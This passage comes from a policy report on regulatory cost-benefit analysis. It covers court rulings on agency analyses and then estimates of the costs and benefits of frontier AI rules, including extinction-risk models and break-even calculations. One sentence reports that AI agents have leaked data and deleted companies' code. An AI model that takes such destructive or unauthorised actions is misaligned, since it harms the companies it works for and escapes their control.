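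The asbestos ruling also depended partly on the wording of the statute, which required EPA to find the least burdensome option. EPA's failure to estimate the costs of milder options was therefore fatal to its rule, but a court might have excused it under a statute that says nothing about alternatives.

### After Chevron

From 1984 to 2024, courts applying the *Chevron* doctrine accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what words such as "appropriate" require. Old rules are also open to challenge. *How a refinery fire ended a 25-year-old national mental health rule* (Guillén, 2026) reports that a court ruled against one in July 2026, after Exxon Mobil contested a $691 fine, and that the court said the end of *Chevron* may have decided the outcome.

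Courts still defer to agencies on facts and predictions after *Loper Bright*. In *Seven County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how much an environmental study should cover. The agency in that case had studied a proposed railway in Utah without analysing the extra oil drilling and refining it might lead to. The lenient approach of *Baltimore Gas* therefore still applies, at least to environmental studies.

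By contrast, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down a longer form that companies had to file before large mergers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expected the form to take 105 hours instead of 37. At $583 an hour and 3,515 filings a year, the extra cost was about $139 million a year. The FTC claimed that the form would help it catch more illegal mergers and save staff time, but did not estimate either benefit.

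The statute let the FTC ask for information that is "necessary and appropriate", which the FTC thought gave it broad discretion. The judge read the phrase to mean that benefits must "reasonably outweigh" costs, following a 2023 appeals court ruling that had rejected a requirement for $3,000 tracking devices on fishing boats. *Michigan* had required only some attention to cost. The FTC's lawyer was asked repeatedly but could not name one illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have stopped. The FTC's main study, of hospital mergers that raised prices, did not help, because the FTC had used the old form to pick out the problematic ones for closer investigation.

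The demand for an example is not entirely fair, since the FTC may never have learned of the mergers it missed. But it could have checked a sample of old filings to see whether the new questions would have changed its decisions. It could also have easily calculated a break-even figure. The form would have justified its cost by stopping one merger a year that would have cost customers $140 million, though the FTC would still have needed some evidence that the form could do so.

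### Unquantified health benefits in court

EPA's decision to stop putting a dollar value on the health effects of air pollution is now before the D.C. Circuit. Environmental groups and the oil and gas industry both challenged the gas turbine rule in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026). Health groups and a coalition of states also sued over the repeal of the 2024 limits on toxic metals from coal plants. According to the National Law Review, judges are likely to ask why EPA did not quantify health benefits when it had the tools to do so and gave full weight to companies' savings.

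The challengers can quote *Michigan* against EPA. Legal Planet's *Is this the end of cost benefit analysis* (2026) points out that the majority counted "any disadvantage" of a regulation as a cost, including harm to health, and suggests that the definition should also cover harm from deregulation. The legal blog Notice & Comment similarly argues that an agency's method may not be one-sided.

Jeff Holmstead, a former head of EPA's air office, thinks EPA must consider both costs and benefits but has no enforceable duty to do so in any particular way (remarks to NPR, posted by his law firm, Bracewell, 2026). The statute behind the turbine rule helps EPA because it mentions the cost of cutting emissions but doesn't require a dollar value on health. EPA can also cite *Baltimore Gas* on scientific uncertainty. EPA's case is weaker because it continued to publish uncertain cost estimates, much as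 NHTSA did in 2008. Even if EPA loses, the court may only require a better explanation.

### Honest work or a veto

Supporters of judicial review argue that agencies have little reason to produce good analysis if nobody outside the executive branch can enforce it. Opponents reply that judges lack the training to assess economic models, that lawsuits slow rules down, and that judges will be strict with rules they dislike and lenient with the rest. *Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Bull and Ellig 2017) tested some of these claims on 42 cases. It found that courts had competently identified flaws in every major part of an analysis, with no clear bias for or against regulation, and that agencies often improved their work afterwards. But courts were inconsistent about how closely they examined the analyses. Bull and Ellig blame the vague legal standard and want Congress to list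 what an analysis must contain and require agencies to use the best available evidence.

In their later study of 130 rules, Bull and Ellig found that some parts of an analysis scored higher if an appeals court had already reviewed the agency's work on a similar rule under the same statute. This is a correlation, and the higher scores may partly reflect text that lawyers added as protection in court.

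*US Courts on Agency Valuation of Environmental Benefits* lists Sunstein, Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule among those who prefer that judges defer to agencies because agency experts know more than judges, though the paper's author disagrees. Sunstein adds that when scientists can give only a wide range of estimates, as with arsenic, a lawyer can challenge almost any decision. If judges accepted every such challenge, the agency could not regulate or deregulate.

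What agencies did after losing gives some support to both sides.

| Ruling | What the agency did next |
|---|---|
| *State Farm* (1983) | Issued a new rule with a new analysis 13 months later |
| *Corrosion Proof Fittings* (1991) | Gave up; the next asbestos ban came in 2024 |
| *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2005) | Readopted the rule within eight days, lost again in 2006 and never restored it |
| *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008) | Gave carbon a value in later rules |
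| *Business Roundtable* (2011) | Abandoned the rule and wrote new guidance for its economists |
| *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) | Considered cost and confirmed its decision in 2016 |

In three of the six cases, the ruling effectively ended the policy for many years. The six cases are famous, so the share among all such rulings is probably lower.

### What followed the asbestos ruling

The asbestos case is the strongest evidence for the view that judicial review works as a veto. EPA had worked on the ban for ten years and compiled a record of 45,000 pages. According to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*, the ruling left in place only the bans on new uses and on a few products, such as flooring felt and some kinds of paper. For the next quarter century, EPA did not use the same power to ban any other chemical already on the market.

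This is partly because the court told EPA to start with the mildest option and estimate the costs and benefits of each one in turn. For 20 products and six options short of a ban, that would mean 120 separate comparisons, many with hardly any data.

Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, used EPA's archives to argue that the usual account is wrong and that EPA could have justified the ban on cost-benefit grounds with information it already had, but refused to quantify and price many of the harms. EPA also lost years in a dispute with the White House budget office over whether asbestos should be left to the workplace safety agency. On this view, the court punished a real failure, and EPA could have responded with a better analysis, as the Department of Transportation had after *State Farm*. The two explanations are compatible, because adding the missing years of benefits would have been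 easy, but comparing every option for every product would have been much harder.

The ruling probably harmed health less than the decades of delay suggest. American use of asbestos still fell by more than 90 percent over the next 20 years, partly because injured workers kept suing the companies that sold it.

Congress changed the law in 2016. Democrats blamed cost-benefit analysis for the defeat, so their priority was to stop EPA from considering costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. In return, they accepted wider limits on state chemical laws, which numbered more than 1,100 by the 2010s. Rothschild thinks this was a bad bargain, because EPA still has to quantify health risks under the new law and still does it poorly.

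The first results in court are mixed. In September 2026, the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the 1989 asbestos ban, threw out EPA's rule banning 40 of the 53 uses of the solvent methylene chloride (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The court also set aside the finding of risk behind the rule (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*).

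The 2024 asbestos ban came before the same court. A government lawyer told the judges that if EPA could not ban asbestos, it was "unclear under what circumstances EPA could ever ban a chemical", according to ADAO (2026), a campaign group that was among the challengers. On 19 November, Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, dismissed every challenge because none of the companies, unions or health groups had shown standing, the right to bring the case. The judges never considered whether EPA's evidence was good enough. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) points out that this is the first asbestos ban under the 1976 law to survive an appeal.

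## Cost-benefit estimates made so far for AI rules

By December 2026, three American states had laws on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. California's law, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in 2026. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its requirements apply in stages. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Donald Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

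Congress also has drafts to consider. One from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets its threshold for catastrophic harm at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, much like California's law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stricter legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

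Of these, only the AI Act seems to have come with a cost-benefit analysis. The American requirement for such an analysis applies to agencies, not legislatures, and state legislatures usually estimate only what a bill will cost the state's own budget. The accord isn't a regulation, so the requirement doesn't apply to it. None of the federal drafts seems to require an analysis. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks of their models, but those assessments wouldn't show whether the law is worth its cost. If Congress leaves the details to an agency, Executive Order 12866 will require an analysis of any major rule.

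Anthropic's threshold equates 50 deaths with $1 billion in damage. This implies a value of $20 million per death, about twice the usual figure in US regulatory analysis.

### Three official analyses

The European Commission published its impact assessment with the first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, after its Regulatory Scrutiny Board had rejected an earlier version. The Commission compared five options, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI. It chose to regulate high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to encourage voluntary codes for the rest. It expected the developer of an average high-risk system costing €170,000 to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Organisations using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

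In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the EU's draft AI Act, estimated that the law would cost €31 billion over five years and that a small company with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Much of this came from a study for the Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues, who had found that compliance could add up to 17 percent to a company's AI spending and that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up.

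Renda and two colleagues replied that the think tank had misused their figures. The 17 percent was a maximum for companies not already doing any of the required work, and it applied only to high-risk systems, perhaps a tenth of the total. Counting only those systems would cut the €31 billion estimate to about €3 billion. Many companies also already have a quality system, so the two sides disagreed mainly about the baseline.

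The Commission put no money value on the benefits, which it expected to include fewer violations of people's rights, safer products and more trust in AI. Its 2021 cost figures don't cover the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the part that applies to frontier models, because the European Parliament and the member states added those rules later.

In 2024 California's privacy agency estimated that a package of rules on automated decision-making, cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments would cost companies about $3.5 billion in the first year. The automated decision-making rules cover software that largely replaces human judgement in decisions about jobs, loans or housing. CalMatters reported in May 2025 that the agency had narrowed these rules, which cut their estimated first-year cost from $834 million to $143 million. About 90 percent of the companies originally covered would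 no longer have to comply. As with FDA's laboratory rule, the estimate fell because the policy changed, so the lower figure doesn't show that the first one was wrong.

The agency expected benefits of $1.5 billion in 2027 and $66.3 billion in 2036, a 44-fold increase, or about 52 percent a year. At 25 percent a year, they would reach only about $11 billion in 2036. The estimated benefits came from a reduction in cybercrime, which has more to do with the security audits than with automated decisions. The agency gave no money value to fairer hiring or lending, so readers could not use the total to judge the part of the package that concerned AI.

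The third analysis was much smaller. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter on their most computationally demanding AI models, their largest computing clusters and the results of their safety tests. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or $1 million at $200 an hour. The department gave no figure for the risk of leaking trade secrets, or for what the government would gain from the information.

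If the reports cost only $1 million a year in total, they would break even by preventing one billion-dollar disaster every thousand years. The department could easily have published that threshold. In January 2025, Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal, and the department never issued a final rule.

### What it is worth paying to avoid extinction

Researchers have tried to estimate the benefits that these official analyses left out. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), treats human extinction from AI as a one-time risk that comes after a decade in which society can spend money to reduce it. The main calculation counts only people already alive.

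| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value per life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

With the baseline inputs, the model's best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. This spending falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent and rises to 23.2 percent if the risk is 2 percent. It falls to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Counting the welfare of one future generation raises the baseline figure to 29.5 percent.

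Jones also ran 10 million simulations. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. For the United States, 1 percent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

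These percentages look far too high given Jones's inputs. A full year of American GDP is about $85,000 per person. At the baseline, half of the 1 percent risk is removable, and spending the full $85,000 would remove half of that, lowering each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000. Even the first dollars, which do the most good, return only about 40 cents each. The model seems to compare the benefit with one year's spending, although the spending lasts ten years.

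If the cost covers all ten years, the optimal spending at the baseline risk is zero. Spending is justified only if the risk is above roughly 2.4 percent, and the optimal amount is 15.8 percent of GDP at a risk of 10 percent, not 1 percent. Counting one future generation still justifies spending about 5 percent of GDP at the baseline risk.

That correction still leaves a case for spending money on AI safety, but only if the risk is higher or can be reduced more cheaply. Jones cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. If the risk over the next decade were 5 percent, the corrected model would recommend spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year. But the researchers weren't asked about the next decade specifically.

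How well the spending would work is even less certain, since nobody has spent anything close to a year of GDP on AI safety. If a few inexpensive measures would remove much of the danger, they would be worth paying for even if the risk were well below 1 percent.

Jones assumes that AI development will continue and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. An earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), considered whether to pursue AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. Jones found that if AI also reduces deaths from other causes, fairly large risks can be worth taking. An analysis of a rule that slows AI down should therefore count the people who might die because a treatment arrives later, as with drug approvals.

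### Catastrophes that leave survivors

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, makes a similar argument that doesn't depend on extinction. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and argues that governments should do much more to prevent one even if future generations don't matter.

Their risk figure combines three estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next 100 years: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. The calculation goes as follows:

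1. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 percent. The combined risk is therefore 17 percent a century.
2. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is about 1.85 percent per decade.
3. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people gives each person a five-in-nine chance of dying, so each American's risk is about 1.03 percent per decade.
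4. Some people will die of other causes first, which leaves about 1 percent. This is roughly ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

Cutting the 1.85 percent risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save about 190,000 American lives on average. At $10 million per life, that is worth about $1.9 trillion, so any programme that achieves the cut for less would pass a standard cost-benefit test. Jones's baseline inputs imply that even the first tenth of a percentage point would cost around $9 trillion. The two analyses start with similar risks, about 1 percent per decade for AI, so whether spending passes the test depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk.

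AI also accounts for most of the combined risk. If Ord's figure for AI were 1 percent instead of 10 percent, the total would fall from 17 to about 9 percent a century. Ord got 10 percent by multiplying a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20 percent chance that it would lead to an existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, and note that machine learning researchers gave implausibly different answers in an earlier survey when the questions were worded slightly differently. But their argument doesn't depend on an exact figure, because a programme passes a cost-benefit test as long as the risk is above some minimum.

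### RAND's break-even study

In October 2025 RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, published Brian Jackson and David Frelinger's *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*. The paper uses break-even analysis, which avoids having to choose a probability. RAND describes the paper as an account of what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. The risks it covers range from industrial accidents to extinction.

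The two researchers based their scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. Jackson (2026) reports in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that the costs ranged from millions of dollars to billions or more. Across that range, the number of incidents a measure must prevent to break even varies by a factor of a thousand or more.

Analysts can at least count smaller incidents. In the 2026 paper, Jackson argues that these may become routine, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Jackson cites AI agents that have leaked data and deleted companies' code. None of the scenarios from 2025 would be a national catastrophe on its own, but enough of them could make the net benefit of adopting AI negative. A law that covers only harms above 50 deaths or $1 billion would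 exclude most of these incidents, as would an analysis based on extinction.

Suppose a government spends $10 billion on AI safety research, equal to the value of 1,000 statistical lives. The research would be worth its cost if it prevented ten disasters costing $1 billion each, or if it lowered the chance of a disaster that kills all 340 million Americans by about 3 in a million. Analysts could check only the first condition, since they might eventually learn from incident records whether billion-dollar disasters had become rarer.

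### Scenarios first, probabilities second

Analysts have to know what kind of disaster to consider before they can choose a probability or calculate a threshold. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think that not knowing this is the main obstacle for frontier AI. When the FDA reviews a drug that might damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and only have to find out how often the drug causes it. Some of the most serious harms from AI may be ones that nobody has imagined. People also tend to assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

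They propose a process with three steps:

1. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including what causes them and what might stop them.
2. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how likely each story is and how much it would cost.
3. Officials combine the estimates into summary figures and use them to inform a decision. The teams then repeat the process with new stories.

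The model is American terrorism insurance. In 2024 the federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb exploded at 11 in the morning on a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the south-west. Insurers had no past attack of this kind on which to base their estimates.

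Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model, in which disasters arrive at random and each causes a random loss. The expected yearly loss is the average number of disasters per year multiplied by the average loss per disaster. For example, suppose underwriters consider three hypothetical AI-assisted attacks on a power grid.

| Story | Frequency | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
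| Local blackout | Once in 10 years | $500 million | $50 million |
| Regional blackout | Once in 100 years | $20 billion | $200 million |
| National collapse | Once in 2,000 years | $1 trillion | $500 million |

The total is $750 million a year. If the underwriters repeat the exercise assuming a safety rule is in force, the difference between the two totals is an estimate of the rule's benefit. The total will tend to grow as the writers think of more scenarios, provided the scenarios don't overlap.

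The process would probably make an analysis more complete. Separating the two teams also makes sense, because people who have spent weeks on a story may find it hard to call it unlikely. The detail can help underwriters see how many things have to go wrong at once, but it may also mislead them. Psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a vague one, even though each added detail can only make it less probable.

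The terrorism precedent supports only part of the method, because insurers in the Atlanta exercise estimated what a given event would cost them, not how likely it was. In the power grid example, changing the estimated frequency of a national collapse from once in 2,000 years to once in 200 raises the total from $750 million to $5.25 billion, and underwriters have no record to support either frequency.

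### Which input matters most

| Analysis | Result | Input that moves it most |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission (2021) | €6,000–7,000 per high-risk system for compliance | How much of the work companies already do |
| California (2024, revised 2025) | First-year cost of $834 million, then $143 million, for automated decisions | Which companies the rules cover |
| US Commerce Department (2024) | 5,000 hours a year | Hours of paperwork per company |
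| Jones | 15.8% of GDP a year; zero if the cost covers all ten years | Probability of extinction, and how well spending reduces it |
| Shulman and Thornley | About a 1% risk of death per American per decade | Probability of an AI catastrophe |
| RAND (October 2025) | Thresholds for incidents costing millions to billions | Loss per incident |
| Carpenter and colleagues | A method, with no estimate for AI | Probability of the worst stories |

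The official analyses estimated compliance costs and gave almost no value to preventing harm from AI. The research estimates did the opposite, and none of them evaluates a particular law. The two sets therefore can't simply be combined to estimate net benefits.

Of the published inputs, the probability of catastrophe varies most. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, people with a strong record of predicting world events gave a median chance of 0.38 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while specialists in AI risk gave 3 percent. Ord's estimate of 10 percent is 26 times the first figure, though it covers a slightly longer period and a broader class of disasters. By comparison, Jones varied the value of a life only threefold.

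How much a rule would reduce the risk may matter just as much, but there are hardly any estimates of this to compare. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026) comes closest to providing them. It surveyed 24 American experts in three rounds about 11 categories of measures. The experts were pessimistic about the feasibility and desirability of most categories, and became more sceptical with each round. Their answers are a reason to doubt that governments will adopt strong rules, but don't show how well the rules would work.

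The effect of a rule can also fade. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026) models a dangerous capability that becomes cheaper to reproduce. As more people and groups can afford it, the cost of policing them grows even if the policy stays the same. Export controls and similar measures give a limited time to prepare other defences. An analyst who assumes that a rule prevents half of all harm every year for 20 years may therefore greatly overstate its benefit.

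### Guesses about risk and guesses about cost

Some critics doubt that the risk figures mean anything. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer calls pandemics and nuclear war more tangible dangers than AI, and argues that killing every human would be very hard. This is a reasonable objection to treating extinction as likely, but it has less force against Jones's main calculation, which counts only people alive today. By that measure, a disaster that killed 90 percent of them would be nearly as costly as one that killed everybody, and might be much easier to cause.

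Estimates of what AI rules would cost can be just as speculative. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises people in the AI industry for using "speculative" existential risks and an arms race with China as reasons to abandon the strict safety thresholds of the nuclear era. It also rejects their cost-benefit case for adopting AI as fast as possible, which assumes that speed secures America's lead. An analyst who accepted that case would count a lost lead as a cost of almost any safety rule. That cost could be enormous or close to zero, depending on how far behind China is, whether China slows down too, and what a few months' advantage is worth.

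The costs and benefits of Amodei's waiting period depend on the same assumptions. A delay of 60 to 90 days would add little paperwork, so nearly all its cost would come from delayed benefits and a smaller lead. Its main benefit would be a lower chance of catastrophe. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of either the cost or the benefit.

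## Writing a cost-benefit requirement for AI safety rules

If Congress gives an agency power over frontier AI models, it also has to decide what the agency must show before using that power. Such a requirement can favour one result even if it looks neutral.

### An imagined rule on outside testing

Suppose an agency wants independent testers to examine every frontier model before its developer releases it. In October 2026, New York City's council considered a broader bill that would require third-party validation before anyone could market, sell or deploy an AI system. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this could amount to an approval system even for low-risk software. All the figures in the table for the hypothetical frontier-model rule are assumptions.

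| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Cost of testing | $2 billion a year |
| Loss from one catastrophe | $1 trillion |
| Risk of a catastrophe without the rule | 1% a year, or 0.1% |
| Delay to each release | One month |
| Yearly benefits that each year's new models add | $150 billion |
| Deaths in the worst case | 335 million, nearly everyone in the United States |
| Value per death avoided | $10 million |

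If testing is the only cost counted, at $2 billion a year, the rule must cut the yearly risk of a $1 trillion loss by 0.2 percentage points to break even. If the starting risk is 1 percent, testing has to remove a fifth of it. If the starting risk is 0.1 percent, removing all of it would be worth only $1 billion a year, so the rule could not break even. The choice of starting risk can therefore decide the result regardless of how well testing works.

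A risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up to about 10 percent over a century, which is Ord's figure for AI. But Ord was estimating the risk of an existential catastrophe, which would cost far more than $1 trillion. An analyst who combines his probability with a $1 trillion loss will greatly understate the benefits of the rule, even though the probability comes from a respectable source.

If the rule delays every release by a month, users are always a month behind, which costs $150 billion ÷ 12 = $12.5 billion a year. This raises the total cost to $14.5 billion, so the rule must reduce risk by 1.45 percentage points to break even. With a starting risk of 1 percent, it fails even if testing eliminates that risk.

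Delay makes up 86 percent of the cost, and most of the evidence on it would come from developers, who know their own schedules and revenues and have an interest in a high estimate. If the $150 billion is the value of all models in use, and only a third of that value comes from the past year's improvements, a month's delay costs $4.2 billion and the threshold is 0.62 points. If the outside testers can work while the developer runs its own tests, there may be no delay.

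The loss of 335 million lives, valued at $10 million each, comes to $3,350 trillion. At that value, the $2 billion rule breaks even by cutting the yearly risk by 0.6 in a million, or by 4.3 in a million when the delay is counted.

This makes some sense because the testing costs each American about $6 a year, which is the value of a 0.6-in-a-million cut in the risk of death at $10 million per life. But nobody could tell whether testing had reduced the risk by one in a million. Whoever chooses the disaster controls the result of this step, so an advocate can justify almost any rule by choosing the worst one.

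| Loss per catastrophe | Threshold, testing only | Threshold with delay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2 prevented per year | 14.5 prevented per year |
| $1 trillion | 0.2 percentage points | 1.45 percentage points |
| 1 million deaths ($10 trillion) | 0.02 percentage points | 0.145 percentage points |
| 335 million deaths ($3,350 trillion) | 0.6 in a million | 4.3 in a million |

The agency can combine several rows into one expected loss. If it guesses that the yearly probability is 1 percent for a trillion-dollar catastrophe and 1 in 100,000 for the worst case, the expected loss is $10 billion plus $33.5 billion, or $43.5 billion a year. Testing has to prevent 4.6 percent of this loss to cover its own cost, and a third to cover the delay as well. If the worst case is ten times less likely, the expected loss falls to $13.4 billion. Testing then has to prevent 15 percent to cover its own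 cost, and even preventing the entire loss wouldn't cover both testing and delay.

These guesses are weak, but readers can see them. The written argument that Phillips-Robins wants alongside such numbers would help too. For example, some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. If the analysis assigned a high enough cost to extinction, the numbers alone might have justified a ban on building them.

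### Five forms of requirement

| Requirement | Who gains most | What a court could review |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whoever has political support when the agency writes the rule | Whether the agency followed the statute and gave reasons, perhaps including some attention to cost |
| Publish an analysis | Groups that can afford to check it, often large companies | Serious errors, if the agency relied on the analysis |
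| Show that benefits exceed costs | Opponents of the rule, unless the agency may count extreme disasters | Nearly every input |
| State break-even conditions and a best guess | Anyone who wants to know what the decision depends on | Whether the agency explained its guess and used it consistently |
| Make the rule temporary, collect data and set a review date | Later officials, and whoever prefers what happens if nobody acts by that date | The original rule and each renewal |

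Without a cost-benefit requirement, officials may learn of a rule's effects too late or not at all. Peltzman's estimate of the cost of the 1962 drug law came 11 years after the law passed. Without EPA's economists, the White House might have loosened the limit on lead in petrol.

Courts may apply a cost-benefit test even if the statute doesn't explicitly require one. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and update them as the official "determines to be necessary or appropriate". A Texas judge read similar wording as a cost-benefit test in the 2026 merger case. The bill leaves more to the official's judgement than the merger law did, but if Congress doesn't want this test, it would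 be safer to say so in the bill.

If past rules are a guide, the analysis that Executive Order 12866 already requires would improve details, such as which models need testing, but would seldom stop a rule that the president wanted. *Could regulatory cost-benefit analysis stop frontier AI*, a 2024 essay based on the literature and conversations with lawyers, came to a similar view. Its tentative guess was that fewer than 15 percent of analyses are good enough to inform the rule when they reach OIRA.

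The most likely failure is that the agency will count paperwork costs and leave out all the large effects, as FDA did for generic drug labels. Congress could reduce this risk by naming the effects the agency must estimate, as it did for the two drinking water rules that scored best in Fraas and Lutter's review. For AI, the list should include delay, products that never appear, and the harm from the worst realistic accidents.

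A strict cost-benefit test can block a good rule whose benefits are hard to measure, as it might have blocked the arsenic limit. It can also pass a rule whose benefits the agency has overestimated, as NHTSA did for airbags. For AI, the agency could choose between loss estimates that differ by a factor of 3,350, so it would be more tempted to pick a convenient figure.

Courts would probably examine such an analysis closely. EPA's retreat after *Corrosion Proof Fittings* suggests that one loss in court can discourage an agency for years.

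The FRONTIER Act contains a strict test for models instead of rules. Independent auditors would judge whether the largest developers had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits of $150 billion a year. It would pass with a yearly risk of just under 15 percent if the auditors considered only trillion-dollar catastrophes, but it would fail at any yearly risk above about 1 in 22,000 if they considered the loss of 335 million lives.

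Auditors also can't determine whether one more safeguard is worth having by comparing the totals. A developer could pass with a 14 percent risk even if a $1 million fix would cut the risk in half. The bill directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for these assessments. Those requirements could specify which disasters to consider and require a comparison with safer versions of the model.

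Requiring both a threshold and a best guess would have filled the gap in FDA's food safety analysis, which gave a threshold but no best guess to compare with it. It would also have made the Commerce Department say what its proposed AI reports might achieve, instead of only how long they would take to write.

Opponents can attack a published guess. However, *Baltimore Gas* suggests that courts will tolerate an uncertain prediction if the agency discusses the uncertainty openly, and *Business Roundtable* shows that an agency has to use the same guess for costs and benefits. Congress could tell judges to check whether the agency gave reasons for its guess, and to let the agency choose among reasonable guesses.

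The fees that have sped up drug review since 1992 are a precedent for a temporary rule. They expire every five years unless Congress renews them, which it has always done. FDA records of approval times and withdrawn drugs let researchers measure some of the effects. But drug companies had a reason to support renewal because they wanted faster review, and an AI testing rule would have less industry support.

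The data would answer only some of the agency's questions. After three years without a catastrophe, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly risk would still be about 63 percent, so the agency would learn almost nothing about that risk from the absence of disasters. But if testers examined 90 models in that time and found a serious fault that the developer had missed in nine of them, the true rate of such faults would probably be between 5 and 18 percent. The agency would also know how long the testing took, and could use that figure in place of its most important guess about costs.

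If a rule lapses when officials miss its review date, its opponents only have to delay the review. They also avoid *State Farm*, which requires an agency to justify a repeal but not an expiry written into the original rule. If the rule stays in force instead, delay favors its supporters.

Some current proposals already contain parts of this approach. The FRONTIER Act requires a review of the rules on safety plans every year and of the size thresholds for models and developers every two years. The Under Secretary may only raise those thresholds, which would narrow the law's coverage. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, emergency orders against a dangerous model would expire after 45 days, or 90 days for a final order, which the government could renew only with a new finding. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into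 frontier AI* reports that a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make release conditional on compliance and have the Department of Energy plan a permanent system, with test results informing later rules.

*Automated Compliance* (2026) proposes a conditional start date instead. A rule would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work, which would cut the rule's cost and help small companies. For the imagined rule, this could reduce the $2 billion but might do little about the $12.5 billion. The proposal also assumes that the danger won't arrive before the automation does.

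The last two forms of requirement seem to fit the evidence best, and they work well together. A statute could require the agency to:

1. publish break-even thresholds for disasters of several sizes, with and without the cost of delay;
2. give a best guess of each disaster's probability and of how much the rule would reduce it, with a range and reasons;
3. apply the same standard of evidence to costs and benefits;
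4. collect data on faults, near misses, delays and spending from the first day;
5. publish a new estimate by a fixed date and say which findings would lead it to tighten, loosen or drop the rule.

### The case for a strict test

Supporters of a strict test worry most about **lost innovation**. Nobody campaigns for a product that never appeared, so an agency may ignore that loss if it doesn't have to count it. The drug record and the size of the delay cost in the example both support them. Writing for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* for light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

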